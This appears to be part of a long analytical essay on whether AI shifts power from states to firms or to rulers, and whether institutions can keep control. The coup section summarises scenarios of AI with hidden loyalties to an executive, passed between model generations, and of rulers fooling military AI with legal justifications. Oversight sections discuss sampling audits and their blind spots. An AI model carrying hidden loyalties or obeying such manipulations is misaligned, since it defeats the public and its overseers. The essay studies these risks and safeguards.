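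Szalai finds Lepore's account of what is being lost close to sentimental, and doubts that a badly paid worker rushing to vote before the polls close experiences democracy as Lepore describes it. It is also somewhat unclear who rules in the artificial state. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* describes it as digital infrastructure that governments and companies use to automate and control public debate. Companies may therefore be taking over functions of the state, or rulers may be acquiring a better tool. Pasquale's version is narrower and easier to check, since one can ask who decides a given dispute.

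### Firms and the decision to go to war

Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that states already share security functions with private firms. Her "architectures of AI" are the data, computing capacity, connectivity, energy and skilled workers that an AI system needs to run. She names three factors that reduce a government's freedom to decide whether to use force.

A few companies hold most of the power over these architectures. By one 2023 estimate, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure. In 2024 Australia agreed to a AU$2 billion project in which a local Amazon subsidiary would build and run a cloud for the country's top-secret military and intelligence data.

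Private firms now also make some decisions about national security. After Russia's invasion in 2022, at least 18 American technology companies helped Ukraine with communications, surveillance and protection against cyberattacks, often for free. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The companies could have chosen not to help, though SpaceX later signed a contract with the Pentagon to supply Starlink in Ukraine.

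The third factor is AI's influence on public opinion. Social media companies use AI to decide which posts about a war people see, and democratic governments find it hard to fight a war without public support.

Hammond-Errey concludes that companies can coerce smaller states by withdrawing a service, influence them through policy advice, or offer them incentives. Her evidence shows that states depend on companies more clearly than it shows that companies have changed a decision about war. She acknowledges that few studies examine how governments decide to use force. Her clearest example of controlled opinion is Russia in 2014, where 97% of people did not believe that Russian separatists had shot down the airliner MH17. But the Russian state controlled the news there, not a technology company.

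### Influence without lobbying

Companies influence governments most visibly by lobbying and donating to campaigns. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, call this instrumental power. They distinguish it from structural power, which a company has when others depend on what it supplies, whether or not it asks them for anything. They add discursive power, the ability to shape what people want.

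The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of how such dependence works in *Politics and Markets* (1977), which Blokland sets out in *Politics is no Match for Business*. In a market economy, companies decide where to invest, whom to employ and which technology to use, but voters blame the government if the result is unemployment or stagnation. The government can't order companies to invest, so it has to make investing attractive. A sensible official therefore considers how companies will react before proposing anything. Lindblom wrote that such an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to do so.

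Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that many reforms automatically trigger their own punishment, in the form of lost jobs or a sluggish economy. Nobody has to organise this, because each company looks at its own costs and hires fewer people. Politicians then learn not to try that reform again.

Lindblom didn't think business always won, and Blokland's own example supports this. The German state of Brandenburg, with 2.5 million people, badly wanted Tesla's car factory, and its ministers celebrated Musk's visits on social media. But at the start of 2022 Tesla was still waiting for its final building permit while officials completed environmental tests and heard objections. The company had planned to start production in July 2021, but the factory didn't open until March 2022.

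Dependence on an AI supplier could work in a similar way, but faster. Suppose a government's tax, benefits and immigration agencies all build their work around one company's model. They write instructions and tests that suit it, and the staff who used to do the work by hand retire or leave. A minister then considers a new tax on AI companies. Let B be what the tax is worth to the government, p the chance that it leads the supplier to withdraw or degrade its service, and D the damage if that happens. The tax is worth having only if

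B > p × D.

If the tax would raise $200 million and there is a 5% chance of disruption costing $6 billion, the expected damage is $300 million, so the minister drops the idea. The company may never learn that she considered it. If the agencies had a second supplier ready, and a failure would cost only $1 billion, the expected damage would be $50 million and she could go ahead.

The companies Lindblom described had power mainly as a group, and they punished a government through the economy over months or years. A sole supplier can stop an office working the same day. It may also provide the software that officials use to assess whether to change supplier. In roughly this sense, oiip's *Infrastructural Capture* argues that private infrastructure shapes what the American government can "know, decide, and execute".

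Much therefore depends on how hard it would be to change supplier, and Pasquale's account of Amazon may mislead here. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that user data and network effects are no longer central to improving AI, and that companies instead compete to build virtual environments in which their models learn by doing. If so, popularity alone doesn't make a model unbeatable, and a government should usually have more than one good model to choose from. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* is less hopeful, noting that the market's main companies had hardly changed in two years, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had the backing of Microsoft and Amazon. Both could be right, since a government might have several models to choose from and still find most of them on the same three clouds, while its own habits and loss of staff make switching expensive even when it is technically easy.

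### When a company's target becomes policy

Companies pursued profit long before AI, but someone has to give an optimising system a measurable target, which it then applies to every case. A newspaper editor who wants readers can still drop a popular story because it might start a riot. A ranking system trained only to keep people watching gives no weight to that risk unless someone builds it in.

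A firm's commercial target turns into policy when its system makes a choice of public importance and no public authority has said how to make it. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) reports that TikTok's recommendations spread inflammatory videos before Kenya's 2022 election. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation found more than 130 videos containing ethnic hate speech and other inflammatory content, with over four million views between them. They found no foreign government behind the spread, only a system that TikTok had optimised for engagement, meaning how much people watch and respond. The views don't show whether anybody voted differently, but they do show that a foreign company's commercial target helped determine what Kenyans saw during an election, a matter on which Kenya's own institutions had set no policy.

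The same thing could happen inside a public office. A benefits agency might pay a supplier for each claim its software closes, under a contract with no terms on wrongly refused claims. If refusing a doubtful claim takes a minute and checking it takes an hour, software tuned to close claims will refuse more of them. The agency will then have a stricter benefits policy that no minister chose, and the state will have given up some control over the policy itself when it meant to hand over only the processing of claims.

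This example also suggests that governments can remedy the problem by writing the goal into the contract and checking the results. They can do something similar for platforms they don't pay. Toma points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks to democratic debate. A company's target acts as policy only where the legislature hasn't set its own, and a legislature that notices this can replace it. However, "healthy public debate" is harder to write into law than a measurable target.

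Some writers go further and treat the software itself as a holder of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes counting certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. The proposal describes what the systems do and doesn't claim that they are persons. But as long as a company's managers can change the system's target, a regulator can give orders to those managers. Treating the system as a separate actor could give them an excuse for what it does.

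### A private court with 60 million cases

The online marketplace eBay is a good test of how far a company can take over a public function. Buyers and sellers brought it more than 60 million disputes a year, according to *Resolving Disputes on eBay and PayPal*, a set of slides by Colin Rule, who ran the dispute system from 2003 to 2011. Hammond-Errey cites the social scientist Vili Lehdonvirta's comparison that this is more than any courts outside the United States hear in a year. The figure is more than a decade old, but software already resolved 90% of cases without help from staff.

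An eBay user files a complaint by filling in a form. The two sides then exchange messages through the site, and most reach agreement. If they don't, the case can go a step higher. Ethan Katsh, who built the first version of eBay's dispute system in 1999, recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that it received about 200 disputes in two weeks. He thinks those 200 probably took more human effort than the later 60 million.

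A public authority can only partly set the goal, which is the first of the four questions. Legislatures still write consumer law, but eBay designed the dispute process, and according to Rule's slides the company's job is to make sure that the marketplace "continues to run smoothly". That usually means treating people fairly, since users who feel cheated leave, but not always. Suppose a platform takes 10% of every sale, and anyone who loses a dispute has a 20% chance of leaving. A buyer who spends $3,000 a year is worth $300 in commission, so ruling against her costs the platform an expected $60. A seller with sales of $500 a year is worth $50, so ruling against him costs $10. A system that maximised commission would side with the buyer whatever the evidence. If the seller had sales of $1 million, it would side with him. A judge who decided cases this way would be committing misconduct, though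 a company might consider it customer service. There is no evidence here that eBay does this.

Courts sit in public and give reasons, but platforms may decide disputes by standards that neither side can see. Public authorities can't easily understand these decisions either. A regulator could demand the records, but it would have to know what to look for in tens of millions of cases.

States can in principle reverse a single decision, because an unhappy buyer can usually still go to court, though few would do so over a typical purchase of $70 to $100. Taking back the whole function would be much harder. If each dispute took half an hour and a judge sat for 1,000 hours a year, 60 million disputes would need 30,000 judges. Even the 10% that software couldn't settle would need 3,000 judges, though they would be spread over many countries.

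Finally, nobody in public office has to answer for the outcomes. In *The Corporation as Courthouse*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo proposes changing this by having public agencies supervise how companies handle disputes (Van Loo, 2016). Supervision would also improve understanding of the process, without requiring new judges.

eBay therefore does badly on the test, but it is less clear that the state has lost anything. Hardly anyone ever sued over an $80 lamp. They complained to the shop or gave up. Van Loo points out that companies' own complaints channels, such as Apple's customer service department, handle hundreds of millions of disputes a year between them, while few consumer disputes even reach arbitration. Most of eBay's caseload is probably new justice, not justice taken from the courts. The view that firms are displacing the state is more convincing where a decision can ruin somebody.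 In *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020), he describes platforms as private courthouses for disputes over speech, lodging, elections and reputation, with the survival of many small businesses at stake. Those are matters on which people did expect a public hearing.

### What the state can still do

The main objection is that companies exist only because the law allows them to. A state grants the charter that lets a company own property and sign contracts. It can tax the company, break it up or seize its buildings, and the company has no army to stop it. Almost all the internet's infrastructure and users are on some state's territory, so most lawyers assume that states can govern the internet. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains this reasoning in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* but disputes the idea on other grounds. Governments do use their power over companies. Nigeria, for example,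 banned Twitter in 2021 after the company deleted tweets by the country's president.

Several writers who worry about technology companies accept much of this. EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* grants that the companies have structural power but says it is hard to argue that the state is retreating. Srivastava and Bullock expect companies to become entangled with states, cooperating on some things and fighting over others, but not to replace them. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the two as parts of one ruling coalition that often quarrels.

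Those who fear a private takeover reply that a legal power is of little use if exercising it would halt public services. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout warns in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* (2025) that the collapse of just one of the three technology giants could cause mayhem. A government that shut one down by court order would face the same risk. It could seize the data centres, but it would need the company's engineers to keep them running. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* adds that European laws, American antitrust suits and crackdowns in India, South Africa and Brazil have not changed who sets the rules of the digital world.

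The reply works well against sudden measures, such as seizure or a ban, but less well against slow ones. A government can raise a tax by one percentage point a year, or pay for a second supplier before it confronts the first. Each of these lowers p or D in the minister's sum. But she has to start before the state is completely dependent, and a second supplier looks wasteful in every year that nothing goes wrong.

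The balance between firms and states also depends on which state is involved. The United States has legal authority over the largest companies, although they sometimes refuse its requests. In early 2026, as Fried describes in *Who Governs the Machine*, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its model. Australia can tax Amazon's local subsidiary but can't seize its head office in Seattle. For smaller states and international bodies, depending on an American company may in effect mean depending on the American government. Hammond-Errey reports that in May 2025 Microsoft blocked the official email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the United States had imposed sanctions on him.

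## The view that rulers gain control and citizens lose it

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, police officers can choose not to enforce a law, and officials can stall, leak information or deliberately lose files. On this view, AI will take that power away from them, either by doing their jobs or by watching them at work. Whoever commands the state would control it more firmly, and citizens would lose the protection that such resistance gives them.

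The protection also applies to ordinary policy. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) explains that new American presidents can issue sweeping executive orders, but these often have no real effect until they change what civil servants do. The essay warns that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the American government, might replace those civil servants with AI agents.

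Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) see this as one of two ways that very capable AI could upset a free society. They borrow from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson the idea of a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Private organisations with powerful AI could push a country towards the weak state. Better surveillance, and software that makes decisions now left to officials' discretion, could push it towards the despotic one. A state that no longer needs its citizens' obedience can do them much more harm than one that no longer needs their taxes, which may neglect them.

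### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people, and each of them independently complies with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them comply is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If an order needs 20 people, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying, it fails 88% of the time. If software does most of the work and the order needs only three people, its chance of success rises from 12% to about 73% (0.9³), because fewer people could refuse, even though each is as likely to obey as before.

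Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they share commanders, training and rumours, and above all watch each other. A captain who expects the rest of the army to resist a coup will probably resist too, while one who expects it to join in is less likely to risk a court martial by resisting alone. So soldiers tend to comply or refuse together, which makes it more likely that all 20 comply. Suppose the mood in the barracks favours obedience half the time, when each soldier complies with probability 0.99, and that the probability is 0.81 the other half. The average is still 0.9, but all 20 now comply about 42% of the time, and all three about 75% of the time.

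The simple calculation therefore overstates how much protection a large number of people provides, and so how much automation would remove. Cutting the number of people needed from 20 to three raises the chance that the order is carried out by 61 percentage points if they decide independently, but by only 33 in the second example. Spare staff weaken the check further, because if any 15 of the 20 are enough and they decide independently, the order goes through about 99% of the time. On the other hand, when people do refuse together, the ruler faces a mutiny rather than one person's refusal.

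A ruler can also make all 20 people more obedient without replacing any of them with robots. If surveillance raises each person's chance of complying from 0.9 to 0.99, and they decide independently, all 20 comply 82% of the time. That is better for the ruler than cutting the number to three and leaving each person's chance at 0.9.

### Coups that need few people

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power gradually, but he thinks a small group could take it. He argues this with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. That was well beyond what existed at the time. They argue that such AI would make coups possible even in established democracies, and identify three risk factors.

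The first is AI that is openly loyal to whoever holds an office. This loyalty can be built in without anyone plotting to abuse it. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state is commander-in-chief and reasonably insists that the robots obey his orders. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority if they conflict. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first and makes only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let it go ahead.

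AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems had replaced the company's human developers, few people would be left to notice, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. They concede that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent system would have been very difficult in 2025, and that detection methods will improve.

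The third risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or senior officials might have far better AI than everyone else and use it for propaganda, political strategy or finding weak points in a constitution, even if the army used no AI. This could help an elected leader dismantle the checks on his power one at a time, or help somebody planning a sudden coup.

Open loyalty seems the most serious of these threats to the state's own control. It works through authority that a president or general already has, so much of it could happen before anyone did anything clearly illegal.

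Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit it for secret loyalties, protect it against tampering even by their own senior executives, and share its capabilities with several independent parties. It says governments should ban partisan uses of their AI, buy military systems from more than one supplier, and make sure no single person directs enough of those systems to stage a coup. Legislatures need their own technical experts so that they don't have to take the executive branch's word for what a system does.

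Some of these rules would have to stay in force under the leaders they are meant to restrain. Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but they think others would be hard for one person to undo. They also argue that even powerful people should want strong rules if they consider the matter without knowing who would end up in charge. A sitting president already holds power, so this argument should work better on rivals who each fear that the other might take control first.

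Rules also need staff. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Watching officials instead of replacing them

Civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) uses cases from democracies and authoritarian states to argue that AI is removing this protection. States already collect a lot of data on their own employees, but they used to keep it in separate systems. AI can merge and analyse the records, so an illiberal leader can find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa concludes that the laws protecting officials'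 autonomy need updating.

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that China's Zero Trust anti-corruption system compared records across more than 150 state databases and picked out 8,700 officials who seemed to be stealing public money or favouring relatives. The officials it was monitoring objected, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019. In the United States, Northeastern Global News' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* mentions reports that DOGE scanned federal employees' messages for hostility to Musk or President Trump.

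The two cases show that officials' freedom from scrutiny isn't good in itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, surveillance raises the chance that the superior knows enough to judge for herself. A minister who learns which inspectors take bribes has more political control, and voters should be pleased. Officials can also use their freedom to obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose. But the same merged database can be used to find a thief or a whistleblower, so it matters who sees the results and what they may do with them.

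One objection is that the surveillance won't be accurate enough. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. If it is 99% accurate, it flags about ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people. Police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system pointless, or act on them and create new enemies. Raising the threshold for an alert would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats.

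Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this, but that is too strong. A system that was 99.99% accurate would wrongly flag only about 100 people. Their point about rare events is also less reassuring for officials than for citizens. Suppose a government has 100,000 officials, 2,000 of whom quietly obstruct it. The 99% system flags 1,980 of them and 980 loyal ones, so about two in three alerts are correct. An autocrat may accept that error rate when dismissing officials, and the loyal officials who keep their jobs will learn to be careful.

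A regime with accurate information still needs people to act on it, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that its henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. China's leaders have a milder form of this problem. According to Rinaldi and Mei (2026) in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. They think AI policing works around this fragmentation without fixing it, and may create new vulnerabilities.

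Some rulers would prefer not to depend on human subordinates. Autocrats usually have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who is good at winning wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Gunitsky, who wrote about this in *Foreign Affairs* with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks AI appeals to autocrats because it seems to offer both loyalty and competence. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, and noted with approval that they can't be arrested. Russia's digital minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

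Gunitsky expects this to disappoint dictators. They would depend on a few engineers to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and couldn't judge that work themselves. Those engineers would decide which threats get flagged and how soon. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors but later auctioned off the empire. After IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and exemptions from military service. Most autocracies can't build the best AI at home, so they would also depend on foreign companies.

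This objection is good for now but may not last. Gunitsky assumes that AI can't maintain itself for the foreseeable future, while the Forethought scenarios start when it can. Moving from thousands of officials to a dozen engineers also brings the ruler closer to the order that needs three people. The engineers have more power over him than the officials did, but there is no particular reason to expect them to use it for the public.

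### Do soldiers' refusals decide uprisings?

The best-known evidence that refusal is an important check on rulers comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's study of more than 100 civil resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In Dawson College's *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (2017), Chenoweth reports their finding that defections by security forces dramatically increase a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. One example is the People Power movement in the Philippines. Soldiers have less reason to change sides when protesters are shooting at them, and *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the pair's article on the research, reports that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than armed ones to win over the regime's supporters.

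The finding doesn't show that the defections caused all the successes. Soldiers often desert a ruler because he is already losing, and a crowd large enough to win them over might have won anyway. Still, soldiers' attitudes probably make some difference, since only they have tanks. Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif, in *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, describe armies as significant veto players and argue that in most cases civilian protesters can't take sole credit for a change of regime.

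Iran's government survived an uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe millions of people protesting across all 31 provinces, the largest protests since 1979. AI cameras had failed to stop women defying the dress code, and they didn't keep the crowds at home. The government relied instead on extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian take this as evidence of the limits of AI. It is also evidence that a ruler can survive a huge uprising if enough armed men obey him. It helps if some of them come from abroad and have no neighbours in the crowd, and robot soldiers would have no such ties either.

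Rulers have hired foreign troops for centuries in case their own soldiers refused orders. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and Gunitsky notes that in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid an American contractor half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreigners to put down revolts. AI would make this protection cheaper and probably more reliable, but soldiers' refusal was already an imperfect check on rulers.

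Armies that change sides also don't always do so for democracy. Chenoweth's example is Egypt, where the army let President Mubarak fall in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor two years later. Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) say in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that mass movements topple dictators but struggle to secure democracy afterwards. Soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. An automated army that truly obeyed the constitution would remove the danger of soldiers defying a lawful government, as well as the protection they provide by refusing unlawful orders. Removing that danger would matter most in countries where generals have often taken power.

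### Slow armies and rival branches

A president who wanted a robot army might have to wait a long time for it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former American company commander, argues against the idea that AI itself will seize power by force, but most of his facts also apply to human plotters. The American military has over 2 million troops. People operate most of its equipment, and very little of that equipment is connected to the internet. Most drones that armies call "AI-enabled" have human pilots, and crews have to launch them. The military has also been slow to replace old technology. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler's longer paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the military's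 adoption of AI.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about coups than about the takeovers Steckler has in mind, because a coup doesn't need the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. In August 2026 War on the Rocks warned that, unless the Pentagon builds up its capacity, AI will stay confined to a handful of early-adopter offices. Such limited adoption wouldn't rule out a few highly automated units. But the army will still have a great many human soldiers for the next several years, and they could defend the government.

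Software for sorting messages and ranking officials also spreads faster than robots, because it needs no new factories and governments already hold the data. Rulers may therefore get better at watching their subordinates long before they stop needing them.

Citizens, courts, legislatures and opposition parties will have AI too. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, agrees that it offers authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it also helps citizens organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also reject the common assumption that AI favours autocracies. Legislatures can use AI to read budgets faster, and courts can use it to draft rulings faster. An opposition party can use it to check in an afternoon a document that took a ministry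 months to write.

Davidson and his co-authors accept that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the most powerful AI, which is why they want developers to share it. But equal access to AI wouldn't give the branches of government equal power. A court with excellent software can rule against a president within an hour, but it still needs somebody to enforce the ruling. If the marshals and the officials who issue payments all work for the president, or if software he controls has replaced them, the ruling may change nothing.

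### AI that obeys the law

A more direct remedy is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. The agents it describes can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, so they could also do many things that would be crimes if a person did them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that a government should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to, before giving them any of its power.

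Laws impose duties on people and organisations. Software is neither, so there must first be a legal basis for giving it duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but without the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether this could work and compares it with Spanish law, which already recognises certain entities without legal personality.

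The harder problem is who decides what the law requires. Suppose a president orders an agency's AI to withhold money that the legislature has voted for. His lawyers call the order legal, a judge disagrees, and an appeal is pending. If the AI defers to the president's lawyers, it will carry out any order they are willing to call legal. If it waits for the highest court, the money may be gone by the time the court rules, or the people who needed it may have gone without for a year. If it decides for itself, the company that trained its legal judgment would have some of the power of a court. And if it refuses every order whose legality is disputed, anyone able to file a lawsuit could block any order.

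Most orders are much easier to judge than this. An AI that refused to fire on peaceful protesters or to cancel an election would stop some of the worst abuses without having to settle fine points of constitutional law. But a careful ruler wouldn't describe the order in those terms. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to produce justifications that persuade military systems to support a coup. The ruler's lawyers would describe the protesters as armed insurgents, and the AI might have no independent way to check.

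When human soldiers receive a disputed order, some comply, some stall, and some call a friend in another regiment. Twenty copies of one AI model that receive the same order and the same legal memo will probably all decide the same way. If the order should be refused, they are a much stronger check than 20 conscripts when the model judges it correctly, but no check at all when the memo fools it. Buying from several suppliers would restore some variety. If an order needs approval from three different models, and the memo fools each of them independently with probability 0.3, it gets past all three less than 3% of the time. But models that learned from much the same legal texts may share blind spots, which would make the real figure higher.

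An AI that follows the law would also follow bad laws. A ruler with a reliable majority in the legislature could legalize purging the civil service or jailing his critics, and the AI would then have no grounds to refuse. A human police officer would have no legal grounds either, but might still warn a critic before the arrest.

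## The view that institutions and human authority will hold

Drift and private takeover both require institutions to hand over many important decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect changes on that scale to take decades, and they think people can stay in charge throughout by fairly ordinary means. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

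### Fast invention, slow adoption

A new technique changes how a society works in stages. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt them, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's World Bank slides, which share the essay's title, use programming as an example. Large language models were the invention and AI code editors the product. Some individuals now build simple apps for themselves, and in the last stage software might become extremely personalised.

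The later stages are slow because people have to change, and a better model does little to speed up that change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to adapt an AI product to each workplace.

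AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm, which includes much of what a state does. Narayanan and Kapoor helped catalogue about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

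There are good reasons for this caution. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. Regulators add to the delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't risk crashes to train them, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero could safely learn from its mistakes and mastered chess in a few hours.

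Adopting AI doesn't always displace people. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

If public offices adopt AI as cautiously as hospitals do, governments will have years to notice and correct problems. But hospitals are cautious partly because a patient's family can sue over a missed diagnosis. Some public offices lack that pressure, since someone who loses a benefit may never learn that software was involved.

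### Control without checking every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable. They think it becomes dangerous only if it also gains power, by which they mean the ability to change its environment. Many AI safety researchers expect very capable systems to gain power anyway, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what institutions allow the systems to do.

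People who hold this view have little faith in making a person approve every decision, because that person either starts approving everything without scrutiny or loses out to a faster competitor with fewer checks. They prefer methods engineers already use, such as auditing a sample of decisions, giving software only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers of this kind after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

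Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 1,000 claims a day. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 167 hours a day, but one person could check a random 50 in a little over eight hours. If the software gets 5% of claims wrong, there is a 92% chance that the day's sample contains at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The office could also wait a week before each refusal takes effect, and stop the system if refusals suddenly doubled. Its managers would keep control of the policy while deciding almost no claims themselves.

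Sampling is much worse at catching rare errors. If the software wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, perhaps because it mishandles an unusual disability, the daily sample has only a 5% chance of including one of these errors. The office would also need to listen to complaints and employ somebody with the authority to act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under human control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Their counterexample is social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a given harm and regulators have been slow. A benefits office looks more like social media, because its mistakes are hard to trace and its claimants can't switch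 to another government.

The essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it offers no direct reassurance about the state's monopoly on force. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that democracy will be safe. They write that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding become more important than the catastrophes other researchers fear, because these risks come from people using AI to get what they want.

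Henry Farrell, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, gives a different reason to think of AI as familiar. He treats it as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, which use simplified pictures of a complex society and draw on more knowledge than any one person has (Sahay, 2026, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*). States have managed to govern even though no minister has read all her ministry's files. But they took a long time to build the courts, auditors and parliamentary committees that keep a bureaucracy in check.

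### How they answer the AI of 2026

AI has improved very quickly since April 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that this shouldn't change anyone's mind. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, restates their thesis as a causal claim. AI has its effects when people deploy it, so people can shape those effects at many points between the laboratory and society. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this sounds "almost tautological". They predict slow change even if capabilities improve quickly, so in their view neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their thesis.

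Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan name recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI with little human help, as one development that would make them more likely to be wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they say that they take it seriously and have begun to test for it. They gave AI agents open-ended research problems, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They think AI is advancing much faster on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on open-ended ones. Many of a government's hardest decisions, such as whether a child is safe at home, are open-ended in this sense.

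Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, adds that reliability has lagged behind capability. He and his colleagues measured both for models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, so an office can give it those and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for deciding cases on its own.

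Narayanan also explains why coding agents haven't made programmers redundant. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing and maintaining it, and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, a project that took 100 days takes 70. He compares future office workers to crane operators, who let a machine do the lifting but remain in control of it.

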